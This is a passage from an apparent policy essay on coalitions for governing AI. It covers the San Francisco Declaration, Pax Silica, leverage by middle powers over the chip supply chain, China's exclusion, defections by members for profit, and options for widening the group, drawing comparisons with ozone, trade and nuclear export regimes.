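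On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. It commits them to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure such as ports and energy networks, and to enforce their own rules more strongly, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, did not sign.

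The coalition's funding is uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a planned US contribution of $250 million to an investment fund, and up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had committed or spent, or whether anyone had won the cargo contract. If the cargo system works, it could help governments trace chips, which they would also need to do under a treaty on computing power.

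But Pax Silica is currently a poor place to negotiate limits on AI. In June, 35 countries endorsed a separate statement on AI under the initiative. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026) summarises the statement as favouring growth over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the coalition, said in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (IANS, 2026) that "there's no ceiling to technology". The coalition's members have agreed to protect the supply of chips, and many joined in the hope of getting more of them.

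In 2024, Japan launched a group of about 50 countries that support the G7's code for AI developers. Members do not have to make their companies follow the code, and countries lose nothing by staying out. The code could become more influential if G7 governments bought AI only from companies that reported on how they follow it and passed an outside audit, because developers everywhere would then have a commercial reason to comply.

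**Middle powers.** Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together so that larger ones could not dictate terms to them. Proposals for such cooperation on AI take two main forms. Some would have countries pool money and computing power to build or test advanced models themselves. Others would have them agree on safety limits and use their place in the supply chain to press the United States and China to accept those limits.

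Restraint by the middle powers alone would achieve little, because they have only a small share of the computing power. But chipmakers depend on Dutch machines, South Korean memory and Japanese chemicals. Leicht's doubts about smaller powers as mediators are therefore less persuasive if those powers can credibly threaten to withhold supplies.

Few of these governments could risk making the threat, however. Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also argues that Europe's lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining position. A more realistic first step is a joint purchasing rule or a shared testing programme, which would give middle powers some influence without a confrontation.

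### Whether such groups can hold without China

An allied group leaves out China, one of the two main developers. That is a decisive objection to capping only American training runs, because Chinese companies could catch up within months. China's absence matters much less for agreements that make members safer whatever China does, such as securing model weights, reporting incidents to one another or tracing chips. In Barrett's terms, states can build a group around actions that are worth taking even when the group is small.

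Chinese state media also argue that such groups make rivalry worse. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the supply chain, and argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation. China's government has an interest in this view, but China's exclusion does differ from how the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders. Countries could escape the protocol's trade restrictions by joining or by meeting the same limits, whereas China can do nothing comparable to free itself from the chip controls. The controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to accept a limit on AI.

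Washington could change this by stating what China would have to do to get more chips, such as registering them and admitting inspectors. But China might take the chips and then expel the inspectors, as North Korea expelled inspectors after years of fuel deliveries. Delivering the chips in small batches, each conditional on continued access for inspectors, would reduce this risk, though China could still use the chips it had already received.

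Excluded countries that are not rivals have their own grievances. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the same date as BIS's announcement of a rule that would make it harder for Singapore to buy chips. The rule may be justified, since smugglers have used the region, but a trusted partner would reasonably ask what it had gained by signing. If membership doesn't bring access to chips, access can't be the exclusive benefit that makes outsiders want to join. Poorer countries may need different terms. Nordhaus would exempt them from the climate club's obligations until their incomes rose, and the ozone fund paid for much of their transition.

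Profit also draws members away from these agreements. In the 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, despite an allied embargo. Members can also weaken the rules openly. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from a condition that the group still applied to others, and China has built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had agreed to do so before joining the group. On AI, the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 chip to China in 2025 and negotiated a 15% share of the revenue. Allies that give up sales for a common policy will notice when the country leading it profits from an exception.

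A group could reduce these temptations by sharing the cost of lost exports and publishing every licence its members grant. The United States can also enforce its rules abroad by threatening to cut companies off from American technology. This threat works well while that technology is hard to replace, but it also gives allies a reason to develop alternatives.

### Widening a small group or splitting into blocs

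The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 members in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, now has 166, including China. The ozone agreement became universal. In both cases, members had something outsiders wanted, and outsiders could get it by agreeing to rules they found acceptable.

Countries could instead divide into two groups, one around American chips and another around Chinese models and the World AI Cooperation Organization. Some would probably join both, which would soften the split, but neither group would have much reason to slow down while the other continued.

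China's progress in making its own chips will determine how long the United States and its allies can use access to theirs as an incentive. Based on Epoch AI's forecasts, that access could remain valuable for several years. Export controls preserve this advantage in the short run but also encourage China to improve its own chips. The allies would therefore do better to offer terms for admission early, while access to their chips is still worth a concession.

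Countries could also join on different terms. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) models a core of the United States and the EU that sets a high carbon price, while other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. The core raises its own price because others then have to raise theirs. In the model, emissions fall four and a half times as much as they would without coordination. In a similar AI group, countries that only host data centres could be asked to register chips and identify large customers, while countries with frontier developers would also accept limits on training. But the core would have to act first, and the United States has not agreed to do so.

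Admitting more members can also bring back the deadlock that a small group was meant to avoid. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, and since 2016 China has opposed India's attempt to join. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member group on arms and dual-use exports, also needs consensus, and Russia is a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it became very difficult for the group to agree on new controls, so the United States and several allies adopted matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement. A small AI group that hopes to admit China later should therefore adopt majority voting for routine decisions, such as updating a list of controlled chips, before it admits new members.
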